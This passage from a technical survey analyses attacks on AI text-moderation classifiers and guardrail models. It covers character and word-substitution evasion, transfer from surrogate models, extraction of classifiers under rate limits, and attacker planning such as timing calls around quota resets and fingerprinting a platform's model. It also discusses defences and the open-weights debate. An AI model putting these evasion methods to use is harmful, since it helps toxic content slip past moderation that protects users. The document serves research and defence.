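More exhaustive searches need far more queries. Under the strictest rules for replacements, Yoo and colleagues raised the success rate on Yelp reviews from 33.7% to 47.2% by switching from deletion to particle swarm optimisation, a method that evolves a population of candidate texts. The average number of queries rose from 189 to 20,279, which would take more than five hours per review at one query per second, or about four days under a cap of 5,000 a day. A rate limit does hinder this search, but an attacker who falls back on deletion loses only about 14 percentage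 points of success.

White-box access also prevents the target's operator from limiting or even seeing the attacker's queries, an advantage these counts don't include. Attackers can have the same advantage against a model whose weights they lack, as long as text crafted on another model also fools it.

### Making the text on one model and posting it to another

To test this with Perspective, Gil and colleagues trained a surrogate model on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Perspective's parent company, Alphabet, had released with toxicity labels. They then ran HotFlip on the surrogate with 13,815 toxic sentences. For every flip, they recorded the sentence just before the flip, the position of the character to change, and the new character.

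From these records they trained a second neural network, the generator, to predict the next flip from the sentence alone. The generator needed about five flips per sentence, compared with 4.5 or 4.6 for HotFlip. Because it doesn't compute gradients or run a search, it was 19 to 39 times faster, depending on the width of HotFlip's beam. On the team's hardware, it took about 0.06 seconds per sentence instead of one to two seconds.

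For the test on Perspective, the generator altered 136 toxic sentences until the surrogate's toxicity score fell below 0.5, without any feedback from Perspective. Perspective then misclassified 42% of the altered sentences, or about 57.

That figure depends on a generous definition of "misclassified". The team counted a score above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain, and it included uncertain sentences among the misclassified. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, so many of the sentences probably still scored above 0.5. A site using the Talk commenting system's default threshold of 0.8 would have published more than 42% of them, and one with a threshold of 0.5 would have published fewer.

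The generator saves only computing time, since running HotFlip itself on the surrogate would also have taken no queries to Perspective. Transfer is what gets an attacker around a rate limit. It happens because classifiers trained on similar comments learn to rely on similar words and have trouble with similar misspellings. The surrogate here was not trained on Perspective's output, unlike surrogates that attackers train on the output of their target.

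Li and colleagues found that TextBugger's attacks also transfer between models. Of the comments altered to fool their logistic regression model, 38.1% also fooled Perspective. The rate was 26.4% for one of their neural networks and 23.1% for the other, an LSTM. The LSTM was the easiest of the three models to attack directly but the worst surrogate for Perspective, so an attacker can't judge a surrogate by how easy it is to fool. The transfer rates for the other four systems ranged from 25.7% to 54.3%. The team concluded that attackers can use transfer even against online platforms that limit calls.

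Comparing this with the direct attack shows roughly how much queries help. About 71 scored queries per comment gave a 60% success rate on Perspective, while attacks with no test queries succeeded up to 38% of the time. If each version of a comment had an independent 38% chance, an attacker who posted three different versions would get at least one through 76% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the versions would tend to fail together, but three posts fit under any of the posting limits discussed so far.

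Transfer rates can mislead because some altered texts are no longer toxic. For *TaeBench* (2024), Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues ran 25 attacks, including TextBugger, on three local toxicity classifiers and collected 936,742 altered texts that fooled them. When people checked a sample, only 88.5% were still toxic. One attack had replaced "idiots" with "organisations" and "stupidity" with "achievements", so a classifier would be right to pass the result. Automatic filters cut the collection to 264,672 texts, of which people judged about 94% toxic.

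The other problem is that classifiers also miss toxic texts that nobody has altered, so Zhu and colleagues reported the miss rates for both the original and the transferred texts. Detoxify and Llama Guard are moderation models that anyone can download, and the OpenAI model is older than the company's current one.

| System | Wikipedia comments: original | Wikipedia comments: altered | Tweets: original | Tweets: altered |
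|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |

Llama Guard's failure rate on the altered texts was 77.2%, but more than half of that was already present on the originals. On the Wikipedia comments, OpenAI's model did slightly better on the altered texts than on the originals, so there is no sign that the attacks transferred in that case. The two columns don't cover quite the same comments, because the altered texts come only from originals that the attacks managed to disguise from a local model.

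### Defences and a new Perspective

Both teams tried training the target on adversarial text, with very different results. Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered comments to the training data, after which their LSTM misclassified 11.0% of adversarial comments, down from 94.8%. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on HotFlip's output, and HotFlip still succeeded 69.3% of the time. The HotFlip test is harder because the attacker can search again using gradients from the retrained model. Li and colleagues tested their retrained model on adversarial comments they already had, so their figure is closer to the success rate of an attacker who reuses a stored list of disguises than to that of an attacker who has the new weights.

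Spell checking cut TextBugger's success rate from 61.8% to 14.8% on IBM's classifier, but only from 60.1% to 35.6% on Perspective. The spell checker corrected fewer than 10% of the edits that replaced one real word with another.

Perspective's developers later replaced the model, so the 2018 and 2019 attack results apply only to the earlier one. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, which has no fixed vocabulary. It reads the individual bytes of a comment and learns how to group them, partly to cope with misspellings and deliberate disguises. The paper reports better results on disguised text but notes that the work is ongoing. Reading characters is not a complete defence, since the network that HotFlip fooled 98% of the time also read characters.

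### The same attacks in 2026

Yang and colleagues reran TextBugger and two similar attacks in 2026 to compare them with their own attack, which is based on text layout. They used 249 toxic sentences of up to ten words and tested thirteen systems, some built for moderation and some general-purpose models asked to moderate. They reported the evasion rate, the share of harmful texts not flagged. For ten of the systems, the paper also gives detection rates on unaltered text in five categories of harm, and the last column below shows these as miss rates.

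| System | TextBugger evasion rate | Misses on unaltered text, lowest to highest category |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.3% | not given |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 37.8% | 25.0–55.1% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 32.9% | 11.4–39.1% |
| Perspective | 32.5% | 5.6–38.4% |
| Enkrypt AI | 24.9% | 2.8–34.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.9% | 2.3–25.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.9% | 0–24.6% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 18.9% | 2.8–22.5% |
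| Amazon Comprehend | 16.9% | 2.8–21.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4% | not given |
| Amazon Nova Lite 2.0 | 8.4% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 0–10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 0–8.0% |

On all ten systems with both figures, TextBugger's evasion rate falls within the range of miss rates for the different categories of unaltered text. Insults always have the highest miss rate and are also the largest category; the percentages fit 138 insults among the 249 sentences. OpenAI's model missed 31 of those insults before any alteration. If the comparison used the same sentences, these misses alone account for 12 percentage points of the model's 18.9% evasion rate. Some sentences belong to several categories, so the category figures can't simply be averaged into an overall miss rate.

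To separate the attack from the baseline, let m be the share of unaltered texts that a system misses and s the attack's success rate on the texts it catches. If the texts it missed at first stay missed, then

evasion rate = m + (1 − m) × s

If a system misses 20% of toxic texts before any attack (m = 20%), its measured evasion rate is 20% under an attack that does nothing, and only 28% under one that succeeds on a tenth of the texts the system would otherwise catch.

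The other attacks in the comparison suggest that s was small. DeepWordBug, an older program that makes only spelling changes, matched TextBugger's evasion rate to one decimal place on Azure, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and ShieldGemma 2B. In the 2018 tests on Perspective, TextBugger succeeded 60.1% of the time and DeepWordBug 33.5%. In 2026, their evasion rates on Perspective were 32.5% and 32.4%. Two attacks of different strength would be unlikely to have such similar rates on so many systems unless most of the texts that evaded detection would have done so without the attacks' changes.

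A high baseline miss rate is also a likely explanation for the results on ShieldGemma 2B, where all three older attacks scored between 62.3% and 62.6%. The larger ShieldGemma model missed 55.1% of unaltered insults, but the paper gives no figures for the 2B model on unaltered text.

The fall in Perspective's rate since 2018 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because the 2018 comments averaged 55 words and these sentences have at most ten. A short sentence gives an attacker fewer words to alter before the meaning changes. Bespalov and colleagues avoided the baseline problem by attacking only texts the classifier had already caught. Retesting the thirteen systems the same way would show how much TextBugger still adds.

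## Detoxify and Llama Guard: moderation models anyone can run locally

Anyone can download three of the thirteen systems in that comparison, Llama Guard 3 and the two sizes of ShieldGemma, and run them on their own machine. Local models let a small site screen posts without building a classifier or sending them to another company. They also give an attacker the weights that HotFlip needs. How much that helps depends on whether the attacker knows which model a platform uses and whether the platform has changed it.

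### The models and their terms

Detoxify is a Python library that Laura Hanu and James Thewlis built at Unitary, a content moderation company. They trained its three main classifiers on comments that Jigsaw released for competitions between 2018 and 2020. One is for ordinary English comments, another is designed to reduce bias against comments that mention particular identities, and a third covers seven languages. Detoxify takes one text or a list of texts and returns scores for toxicity and, depending on the classifier, for categories such as threats and insults.

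The current version of Unitary's *Detoxify* library is 0.5.4, according to its documentation. An update in October 2026 mainly kept the library working with newer versions of Python and other software. Unitary intends Detoxify for research, for further training on other data, and for helping moderators flag harmful content faster. It warns that a comment containing swear words will probably score as toxic whatever the author's tone.

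The other open models are much larger and derive from the language models behind chatbots. Meta's latest is Llama Guard 4, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It takes a list of harm categories and a conversation, then outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories involved if the conversation is unsafe. A site can rewrite the categories to match its own rules. Meta designed the model to screen people's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, but a site can also use it to screen users' posts.

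Google's ShieldGemma does a similar job. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper about a rival model from the software company ServiceNow, says the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

A site that uses gpt-oss-safeguard writes the whole policy itself. The model reads the policy along with each text, decides whether the text breaks it, and explains its reasoning. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, for example. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) warns that the model can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still do better. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which texts its internal version of the model examines.

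Roblox (2025), the gaming platform, built Roblox Guard 1.0 for a service that lets game developers add text from language models to their games. Roblox Guard checks both what players type and what the language model writes back. Platforms rarely name the moderation model they use, but Roblox named its model and published the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Licence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | up to 0.3 billion | Apache 2.0 | score for each category |
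| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Llama 4 Community License | safe or unsafe, with categories |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9 billion | "permissive", according to *AprielGuard* | whether a text breaks a policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | decision with reasoning |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 8 billion | OpenRAIL, plus Meta's licence for the underlying Llama 3.1 | violation or not |

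Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model. Meta's licence has more conditions, and people must accept it before downloading Llama Guard from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenRAIL licences forbid a list of harmful uses. These terms are unlikely to deter someone who plans to break a platform's rules.

An attacker who has Llama Guard's weights can also get score feedback from it, not just its one-word label. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai for software that runs the model, notes that the software returns no numeric score. But to choose its answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and anyone running it can read the probability of "unsafe".

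### What running a model locally removes

The operator of a hosted service can slow an attacker down, log the attempts, close the account and change the model without notice, but none of these measures affects an attacker with a local copy of the model.

The attacker's own hardware still limits how fast they can check texts. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, found that Roblox Guard took 0.87 seconds to process a typical text on a rented cloud server. At that speed, checking 1,000 texts one after another would take 14.5 minutes, not much less than the 17 minutes required under Perspective's default quota. But the attacker can speed this up by processing texts in batches or renting more servers, without anyone's permission.

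Smaller models are also much faster. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, an open moderation model with 395 million parameters. It matched a model three times its size that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and used about a hundredth of the computation.

Without a log, nobody can see that one person has tested a thousand versions of the same comment, so even a limit based on text similarity can't work. Failed attempts carry no penalty because the attacker hasn't submitted anything.

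A local copy also stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas Jigsaw could make an attacker's saved evasions stop working by retraining Perspective. But the model's name doesn't identify the copy. Unitary replaced the weights of two Detoxify classifiers in 2021, and it warns in the model card for *unbiased-toxic-roberta* that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the library. An attacker who tests on the wrong copy is unknowingly using a surrogate model. Anyone trying to reproduce published results for "Detoxify" can also use the wrong copy if the researchers didn't give the version.

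An open model offers these advantages only when it is run locally. Unitary also offers Detoxify as a hosted service, and queries sent to that service pass through Unitary's servers.

### ToxicTrap: attacks without a query limit

ToxicTrap illustrates what an attacker can do to a local model like Detoxify. Bespalov and colleagues trained three classifiers from BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT. Two classified comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and the third classified tweets as harmless, offensive or hateful. For each word it targeted, the attack tried several spelling changes and up to 20 related words, and it rejected versions that strayed too far from the original meaning.

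These are the results for one of the comment classifiers and the tweet classifier under four kinds of search:

| Search | Comments: success | Comments: queries | Tweets: success | Tweets: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by gradient | 98.7% | 27 | 67.6% | 50 |
| Words ranked by placeholder | 99.3% | 48 | 72.2% | 48 |
| Genetic search | 92.7% | 846 | 80.5% | 1,026 |
| Beam search | 99.7% | 659 | 90.1% | 442 |

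Using gradients saved 21 queries per comment but none per tweet. Tweets are short, so testing every word takes few queries, and the gradient's less accurate ranking probably wastes queries later, when the attack tries replacing the wrong words. The main benefit of a local copy is therefore unlimited free scores.

Those scores make searches that need many queries practical. Beam search raised the success rate on tweets from 72% to 90% but needed nine times as many queries. The whole run took 49 minutes. If it covered every toxic tweet the classifier had caught, about 1,970, it used some 870,000 queries. That many would take ten days at one query per second, and nearly 48 years through a posting form that allowed 50 posts a day, even if the form returned scores.

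Spelling repair would not have stopped most of these attacks. The placeholder search still succeeded on 96.8% of comments and 66.7% of tweets when it could use only related words, not spelling changes.

These figures cover only texts that the classifier had caught. The comment classifier had caught just 60% of the toxic comments, so an attacker could have posted the other 40% unaltered. As in TaeBench, some successful replacements also remove the offence, such as "lousy" for a swear word in one of the paper's examples. The true success rate is therefore somewhat lower than the one in the table, especially on tweets, where a single word is often the whole insult.

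### Three platforms with the same kind of model

Suppose three platforms each allow 50 posts a day and an attacker wants to disguise one toxic post. Searching for a disguise takes 442 queries, the average for beam search on tweets. All three platforms screen posts with an open model, but each uses it differently.

| How the platform uses the model | Offline queries | Submissions | Time under the posting limit |
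|---|---|---|---|
| Known version, unchanged | 442 | 1 | same day |
| Known version, fine-tuned | 442 for each disguise | about 4, if a quarter of disguises transfer | same day |
| Undisclosed model | none | 442, if the form returned scores | 9 days |

If a platform uses a known version of the model unchanged, an attacker can run the whole search on their own computer, keep a version of the post that passes comfortably, and submit it once. The posting limit doesn't delay that post, but it still restricts volume, so an attacker with 1,000 disguised posts would need 20 days to publish them from one account.

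Testing an attack on a local copy of the model is reliable only if the attacker reproduces everything the platform does to a post before and after the model processes it. This includes any spelling correction, the length at which long texts are cut off, the decision threshold and any human review. A model that reasons before answering adds some randomness, because its reasoning may vary between runs. When Na had such a model redo its reasoning, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of inputs.

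Roblox comes closest to this case, since anyone can download Roblox Guard and test prompts on it. But an attacker has to get both the prompt and the language model's reply past the filter. Roblox also says it keeps improving its safety systems, so the live model may no longer match the published one.

Moving the threshold is the smallest change a platform can make to a public model, and it offers little protection. The scores stay the same, so an attacker can use a local copy to revise a post until it scores well below any likely threshold. This takes more queries and may be impossible for some posts, but the platform can't limit queries to a local copy.

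Fine-tuning the downloaded model, which means training it further on the platform's own examples, changes its scores. The public copy is then a surrogate for the platform's model, and how closely the two match depends on which rule the post breaks. Nandwana and colleagues trained one version of Roblox Guard only on public data and another on public data plus synthetic examples, most of them based on Roblox's policies. On BeaverTails, a public benchmark of general harms, the two versions had similar F1 scores, 85.3% and 87.3%. On a benchmark built around Roblox's own rules, the public-data version scored 20.3% and the full version 79.6%.

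Other open models also did badly on Roblox's rules, which cover matters such as directing players to other sites and asking for donations. ShieldGemma scored 55.5% and Llama Guard 3 only 3.5%. Llama Guard 3 would pass almost everything that breaks Roblox's rules even before any editing, so an attacker rehearsing on it couldn't learn which edits were needed. A public model should be a much better guide for ordinary insults, which nearly every moderation model learns to recognise. However, these benchmarks test how well models apply rules to unaltered text, so they don't measure how often a disguise that fools one model also fools another.

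A platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can change the model's behaviour without retraining it, because the policy is part of the input. An attacker has the weights but not the text of the policy. They could write a substitute based on the platform's published rules, which would probably work for clear violations and less well for borderline ones.

The table's transfer rate of one in four is a cautious guess based on TextBugger, whose disguises transferred from surrogates to Perspective between 23% and 38% of the time. If each disguise succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would need four submissions on average. Three of those would be flagged, which may matter more to the attacker than the delay.

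If the platform doesn't disclose which model it uses, the attacker is back to black-box access and has to search through the posting form. The nine days in the table are optimistic, because the form doesn't return the scores that beam search needs to rank versions.

Hiding the model's name may not protect a platform for long if it runs a popular model unchanged. Different models disagree about some texts, so the platform's decisions on those texts reveal which model it uses. With five plausible candidates, three well-chosen submissions could in principle be enough, since each yes-or-no answer can rule out about half. A fine-tuned model or a combination of several models is much harder to identify this way.

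### Training a classifier on its own failures

Platforms that have the model's weights can also use the attack programs for defence, by retraining the classifier on the disguised text that fooled it. The HotFlip and TextBugger papers both used this method, called adversarial training.

Bespalov and colleagues tried this in two ways on the tweet classifier. They trained one version on examples from ToxicTrap itself and another on examples from five older attacks, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, so the second version had not been trained on ToxicTrap. They then ran ToxicTrap on each retrained model, as the HotFlip team had done with its own attack. Recall in this table is the share of unaltered tweets in each class that the model labels correctly, averaged over the three classes.

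| Training data | ToxicTrap success | Queries per attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets | 72.2% | 48 | 0.710 |
| With ToxicTrap examples | 11.2% | 75 | 0.723 |
| With examples from five other attacks | 6.1% | 78 | 0.641 |

The number of queries per attack rose by only about 60%, but far more attacks failed. Dividing queries per attack by the success rate gives the average number of queries needed for one successful disguise, which rises from 67 for the original classifier to about 1,280 for the version trained on five attacks. This increases the time needed from about a minute to 21 minutes at one query per second, or from a day and a half to 26 days at 50 posts a day. So adversarial training makes a rate limit more effective, provided that the attacker doesn't have the retrained weights.

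ToxicTrap also had to alter 33% of the words in a tweet to fool the retrained versions, up from 19%. The extra changes make the original meaning harder for readers to recover.

Adversarial training helped much less on the Jigsaw comments. ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 99.3% to 60.3% on one classifier and from 98.8% to 71.7% on the other. This may be because longer comments give the attack more words to change. The tweet results may also overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because they come from less thorough searches. Beam search did much better than those searches on the original tweet classifier, and would probably find some altered tweets they missed that get past the retrained classifiers.

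The version trained on five attacks resisted ToxicTrap best but did noticeably worse on ordinary tweets. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) had reported the same trade-off, with adversarial training proving effective on altered text but reducing performance on clean text. It proposed giving the classifier information about individual characters as well as words to handle disguised words better. The trade-off isn't inevitable, however, because the version trained only on ToxicTrap examples did slightly better than the original on ordinary tweets.

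Some developers add altered text to their training data without running an attack. The training data for *AprielGuard* includes typos, numbers in place of letters, paraphrases and reordered sentences. This takes less compute than adversarial training because it needs no search, but the changes don't target the model's specific weaknesses.

A platform that retrains its copy and keeps the new weights private also makes it harder for attackers to reuse altered text that worked on the public version. In the first example in the ToxicTrap paper, replacing one word lowered a sentence's toxicity score from 92.8% to 0.07%. The retrained classifier scored the same altered sentence at 86.8%.

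### The argument over open weights

The argument for keeping a moderation model secret is that attackers can't use its gradients or test their attacks in advance. The ToxicTrap results suggest that being unable to test hurts attackers far more than lacking gradients. Secrecy therefore achieves little if the operator also runs a public scoring service, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

Releasing weights is also permanent. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, praises gpt-oss-safeguard in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That permanence benefits sites that depend on the model, but it also means a developer who discovers a serious weakness can't recall the copies already in use. A disguise that exploits the weakness would work on every site that still runs that version unchanged, and small sites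 without the staff to retrain the model are the most likely to keep running it.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders need the weights even more than attackers do, because a defender wants to know how many ways of disguising text will fool the classifier, while an attacker needs only one. Finding out takes hundreds of thousands of queries. A site that rents a classifier through an API with a tight quota can't easily run such a test, and usually can't retrain the model on the results. A site with its own copy can do both, and can keep using a version it has tested. It also won't lose the model when a service shuts down, as Perspective's users will at the end of 2026.

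Roblox has released a classifier that detects people sharing or asking for personal information and can recognise creative spelling. According to ROOST, the company also released a set of test chats built around evasion techniques, so outside developers can compare their own classifiers on the same chats.

People who favour openness often cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in an 1883 essay on military ciphers. A key is easy to replace, and a good one is practically impossible to guess. Engineers who follow the principle assume that the attacker knows the design and then measure how secure the system still is.

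The comparison between ciphers and moderation is imperfect because a classifier has no secret as strong as a key. A threshold is a single number, and an attacker can get a post past it by making the score low enough. Fine-tuned weights are a better secret, but a quarter of the disguises developed on a public copy might still work against them. A cipher whose key could be guessed that often would be useless, but a moderation system can still be useful because it already misses some harmful posts and its operators mainly need to keep that number down.

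Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't require platforms to publish their weights. A platform can test its model as if attackers had a copy while keeping the weights private. For most platforms, the sensible choice is probably to start from an open model, train it against the strongest attacks they can run, keep the new weights private, and replace them from time to time. Attackers would then have to practice on a surrogate model and use real submissions to learn which disguised messages get through.

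Roblox already separates public from private in this way with Sentinel, which looks for signs of child grooming across a user's recent messages. ROOST explains that Sentinel compares those messages with two collections of examples, one harmless and one from conversations that moderators removed. Roblox has published the software, but each platform supplies its own examples, so an attacker can study how Sentinel works without knowing which examples a platform uses. Perfecting one message in advance also does little to hide a pattern that builds up over weeks.

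## Datumbox: copying a text classifier under a limit of 1,000 calls a day

Even if a platform keeps its retrained weights private, an attacker can collect its classifications and train a surrogate model on them. This copy should resemble the target more closely than a public model does. One early test of this idea targeted a classifier that labels text as subjective or objective, rather than a moderation system. The classifier came from Datumbox, an online text-analysis service. The case matters because Datumbox set an explicit limit of 1,000 calls a day for free accounts.

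In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018), Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues knew nothing about Datumbox's model or its training data and used only the labels it returned. Disguising a single text is slow when labels are the only feedback. They wanted a model that would give the same answers as Datumbox on any text. An attacker can read scores and gradients from such a model without limit.

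### Ten days of labels

The team collected tweets and sent 10,000 of them to Datumbox, which took at least ten days at one tweet per call. They trained a small neural network on half of the labelled tweets and tested it on the other half. The network's input was the number of times each of 2,000 common words appeared in the tweet.

The copy disagreed with Datumbox on 12.82% of the test tweets that Datumbox labeled subjective and 12.88% of those it labeled objective. A good copy has to reproduce Datumbox's mistakes too, so these figures don't measure how often the copy mislabeled tweets.

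Only five of the ten days of calls went toward training data. An attacker also needs test texts to check how well the copy works, but a few hundred would be enough, so a copy of this quality takes about five and a half days of calls.

### Spending calls on uncertain texts

Most of those calls taught the copy little, because it could already have guessed the answer. Active learning is a way of choosing the texts whose labels will teach it most. Shi and colleagues did it in four steps:

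1. Send Datumbox 200 random tweets, train a rough copy on 100 of them and keep the other 100 for testing.
2. Run the rough copy on a batch of new tweets, which uses no calls.
3. Send Datumbox only the tweets that the copy scores close to its threshold, where it could easily be wrong.
4. Add the new labels to the training data and retrain.

The rough copy's threshold was 0.17, so a tweet scoring 0.18 would be a borderline case and one scoring 0.95 a clear one. The team selected 224 tweets from a batch of 500, 579 from a batch of 1,000 and 1,007 from a batch of 2,000. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same numbers of randomly chosen tweets. The table gives the disagreement for whichever class had more of it, and its call counts include the 100 test tweets.

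| Training texts | Calls | Days | Chosen by active learning | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 33.78% (starting point) | 33.78% (starting point) |
| 324 | 424 | 1 | 28.38% | 31.08% |
| 679 | 779 | 1 | 24.32% | 30.77% |
| 1,107 | 1,207 | 2 | 19.23% | 31.08% |

The best of these copies requires 1,207 labels, which take 1,000 calls on the first day and 207 on the second. If the allowance resets at a fixed hour, an attacker could make the first 1,000 calls just before the reset and the other 207 just after it, finishing within an hour. Collecting the same labels through a posting form limited to 50 posts a day would take 25 days.

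Active learning saves several days but produces a worse copy than training on 5,000 labels. It also wasn't very selective here, since the team sent Datumbox about half of the tweets it considered.

### What 100 test tweets can show

The percentages fit only one division of the 100 test tweets, into 74 that Datumbox called subjective and 26 that it called objective. The 31.08% is 23 of the 74 subjective tweets and the 19.23% is five of the 26 objective ones, so the two figures describe different classes. The 19.23% is also imprecise because the sample is so small. A single tweet changes it by almost four percentage points, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 38%.

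Adding the classes together gives a fairer comparison. The copy trained on chosen tweets disagreed with Datumbox on 19 of the 100 tweets, and the copy trained on random tweets disagreed on 31. That gap is about twice its standard error, so active learning probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from almost nothing to 24 tweets in 100.

A program that always answered "subjective" would have disagreed with Datumbox on only 26 tweets, fewer than the copy trained on 1,107 random tweets. The comparison is a little unfair to the copy, because the team tuned it to do well on both classes, while the program would get every objective tweet wrong. Still, it suggests that the copy had learned very little, so beating it is weak evidence of success. The team also chose the network's settings based on results on the test tweets, which makes the reported figures too favorable.

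Results from such small tests are unstable. In a second experiment on the same service, reported in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) again trained a copy on 100 labelled tweets. It disagreed with Datumbox on 45% of 500 test tweets, only slightly better than chance, whereas the 2018 copy had disagreed 33% of the time. They then added examples made by a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates examples and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Adding 100 generated examples cut the disagreement to 27.4%, close to the 25.8% they got from 3,000 real labels, but adding 300 cut it only to 31.8%.

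*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) raises a more general doubt about active learning. It argues that successful copying mostly reflects the data the attacker already holds, and that choosing queries cleverly adds less than researchers have claimed. Some of the impressive figures combine the effects of data and query choice. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that public data and active learning together doubled a copy's agreement with text classifiers, on a budget of 30,000 queries. But the copy used for comparison was trained on random noise, and real text would be expected to beat noise however the attacker chose it. Shi and colleagues used real tweets on both sides, so theirs is the better test of active learning, although it was small.

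### Does agreement on ordinary text predict transfer?

Someone who wants to evade a classifier needs the copy to behave like the target on altered text. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes copies that match the target only on natural inputs from those that also match it on adversarial ones. Neither Datumbox paper tested for a match on adversarial inputs. Both describe using the copy to find texts that the target would probably misclassify, but the team had no independent labels for which tweets were subjective, so it couldn't measure how well this worked.

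The 2018 copy would probably have been a poor guide to which misspellings would work on the target. It counts 2,000 common words, so a misspelled word normally drops out of the count, whichever letter the attacker changes.

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, did measure transfer, on classifiers that sort news stories by topic or judge reviews. For the news classifier, they collected about 112,000 answers, trained copies on them, used each copy's gradients to find the most important words, and put typing errors in those words. The target and the copy were built from various pretrained language models:

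| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Altered texts that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

The copies were almost equally accurate, yet the share of altered texts that fooled the target ranged from 27.7% to 59.3%. Accuracy here means naming the correct topic, which is not quite the same as agreeing with the target. But the BERT-base target was 94.5% accurate, so it and its BERT-base copy must have agreed on at least 85% of stories. An attacker who tests a copy only on ordinary text could easily overestimate its usefulness.

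Hiding the scores also reduced transfer much more than accuracy. When the news classifier returned only labels, the BERT-base copy's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.0%, while transfer fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. On the other three tasks, transfer fell by between 8 and 14 percentage points. A score shows how close a text is to the boundary between classes, and an attacker who makes small changes to a text needs to know where that boundary lies. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on defending services that return scores, states that training a copy takes far fewer queries with scores than with labels alone.

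These copies needed many more answers than the Datumbox ones. At 1,000 calls a day, collecting 112,000 answers would take 112 days. A copy trained on a tenth as many answers still reached 89.1% accuracy, and collecting those would take 12 days, but He and colleagues don't report how well attacks transferred from that copy.

A surrogate that hasn't learned from the target's answers may also classify different texts as harmful. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested texts altered to fool four BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers on Llama Guard 2. On comments from a Jigsaw dataset, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the attacks transferred. Llama Guard 2 had recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before they were altered, which left few to disguise, so the low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness. On a dataset of hate speech about demographic groups, which Llama Guard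 2's rules do cover, 31% to 42% of the attacks on toxic texts transferred. Copying the target avoids this mismatch, because the attacker learns from the target's answers which texts it flags.

### Copies of real moderation models

By 2025 researchers had applied the method to working hate speech detectors. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and the open model TweetHate. One reason they gave was to avoid rate limits and posting limits. They trained each copy on 80% of a set of 7,282 texts written by language models and tested it on the rest.

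Collecting 7,282 answers from Perspective to build a copy takes about two hours at one query per second. Running TextFooler, a program that replaces words with similar ones, directly against Perspective takes 329 queries per text on average. Building a copy therefore saves queries only if the attacker has more than about 22 texts to disguise, so it isn't worth doing for a single post.

Shen and colleagues found that attacking copies of the classifiers was 13 to 21 times faster than attacking the originals, with a success rate they call acceptable. An ordinary user of Perspective would save even more time. The researchers' direct attacks took 38 seconds per text at nearly nine queries a second. At the default quota, each would take five and a half minutes.

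Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, limiting themselves to 60 Perspective requests a minute. They confirmed the main findings but concluded that the original had slightly overstated them. Shen and colleagues had tested their attacks on 120 texts, six of which got past one of the targets before being altered. When Becker and colleagues drew a new sample of 120 from the same collection, the direct attacks succeeded about six percentage points less often. They recommend larger and more varied samples, advice that also applies to the Datumbox experiments.

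Copying also works to some degree on chatbot safety filters. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, imitated the filters of three commercial systems for less than $85 each in API fees, although their measures don't show how often each copy and its original give a text the same label.

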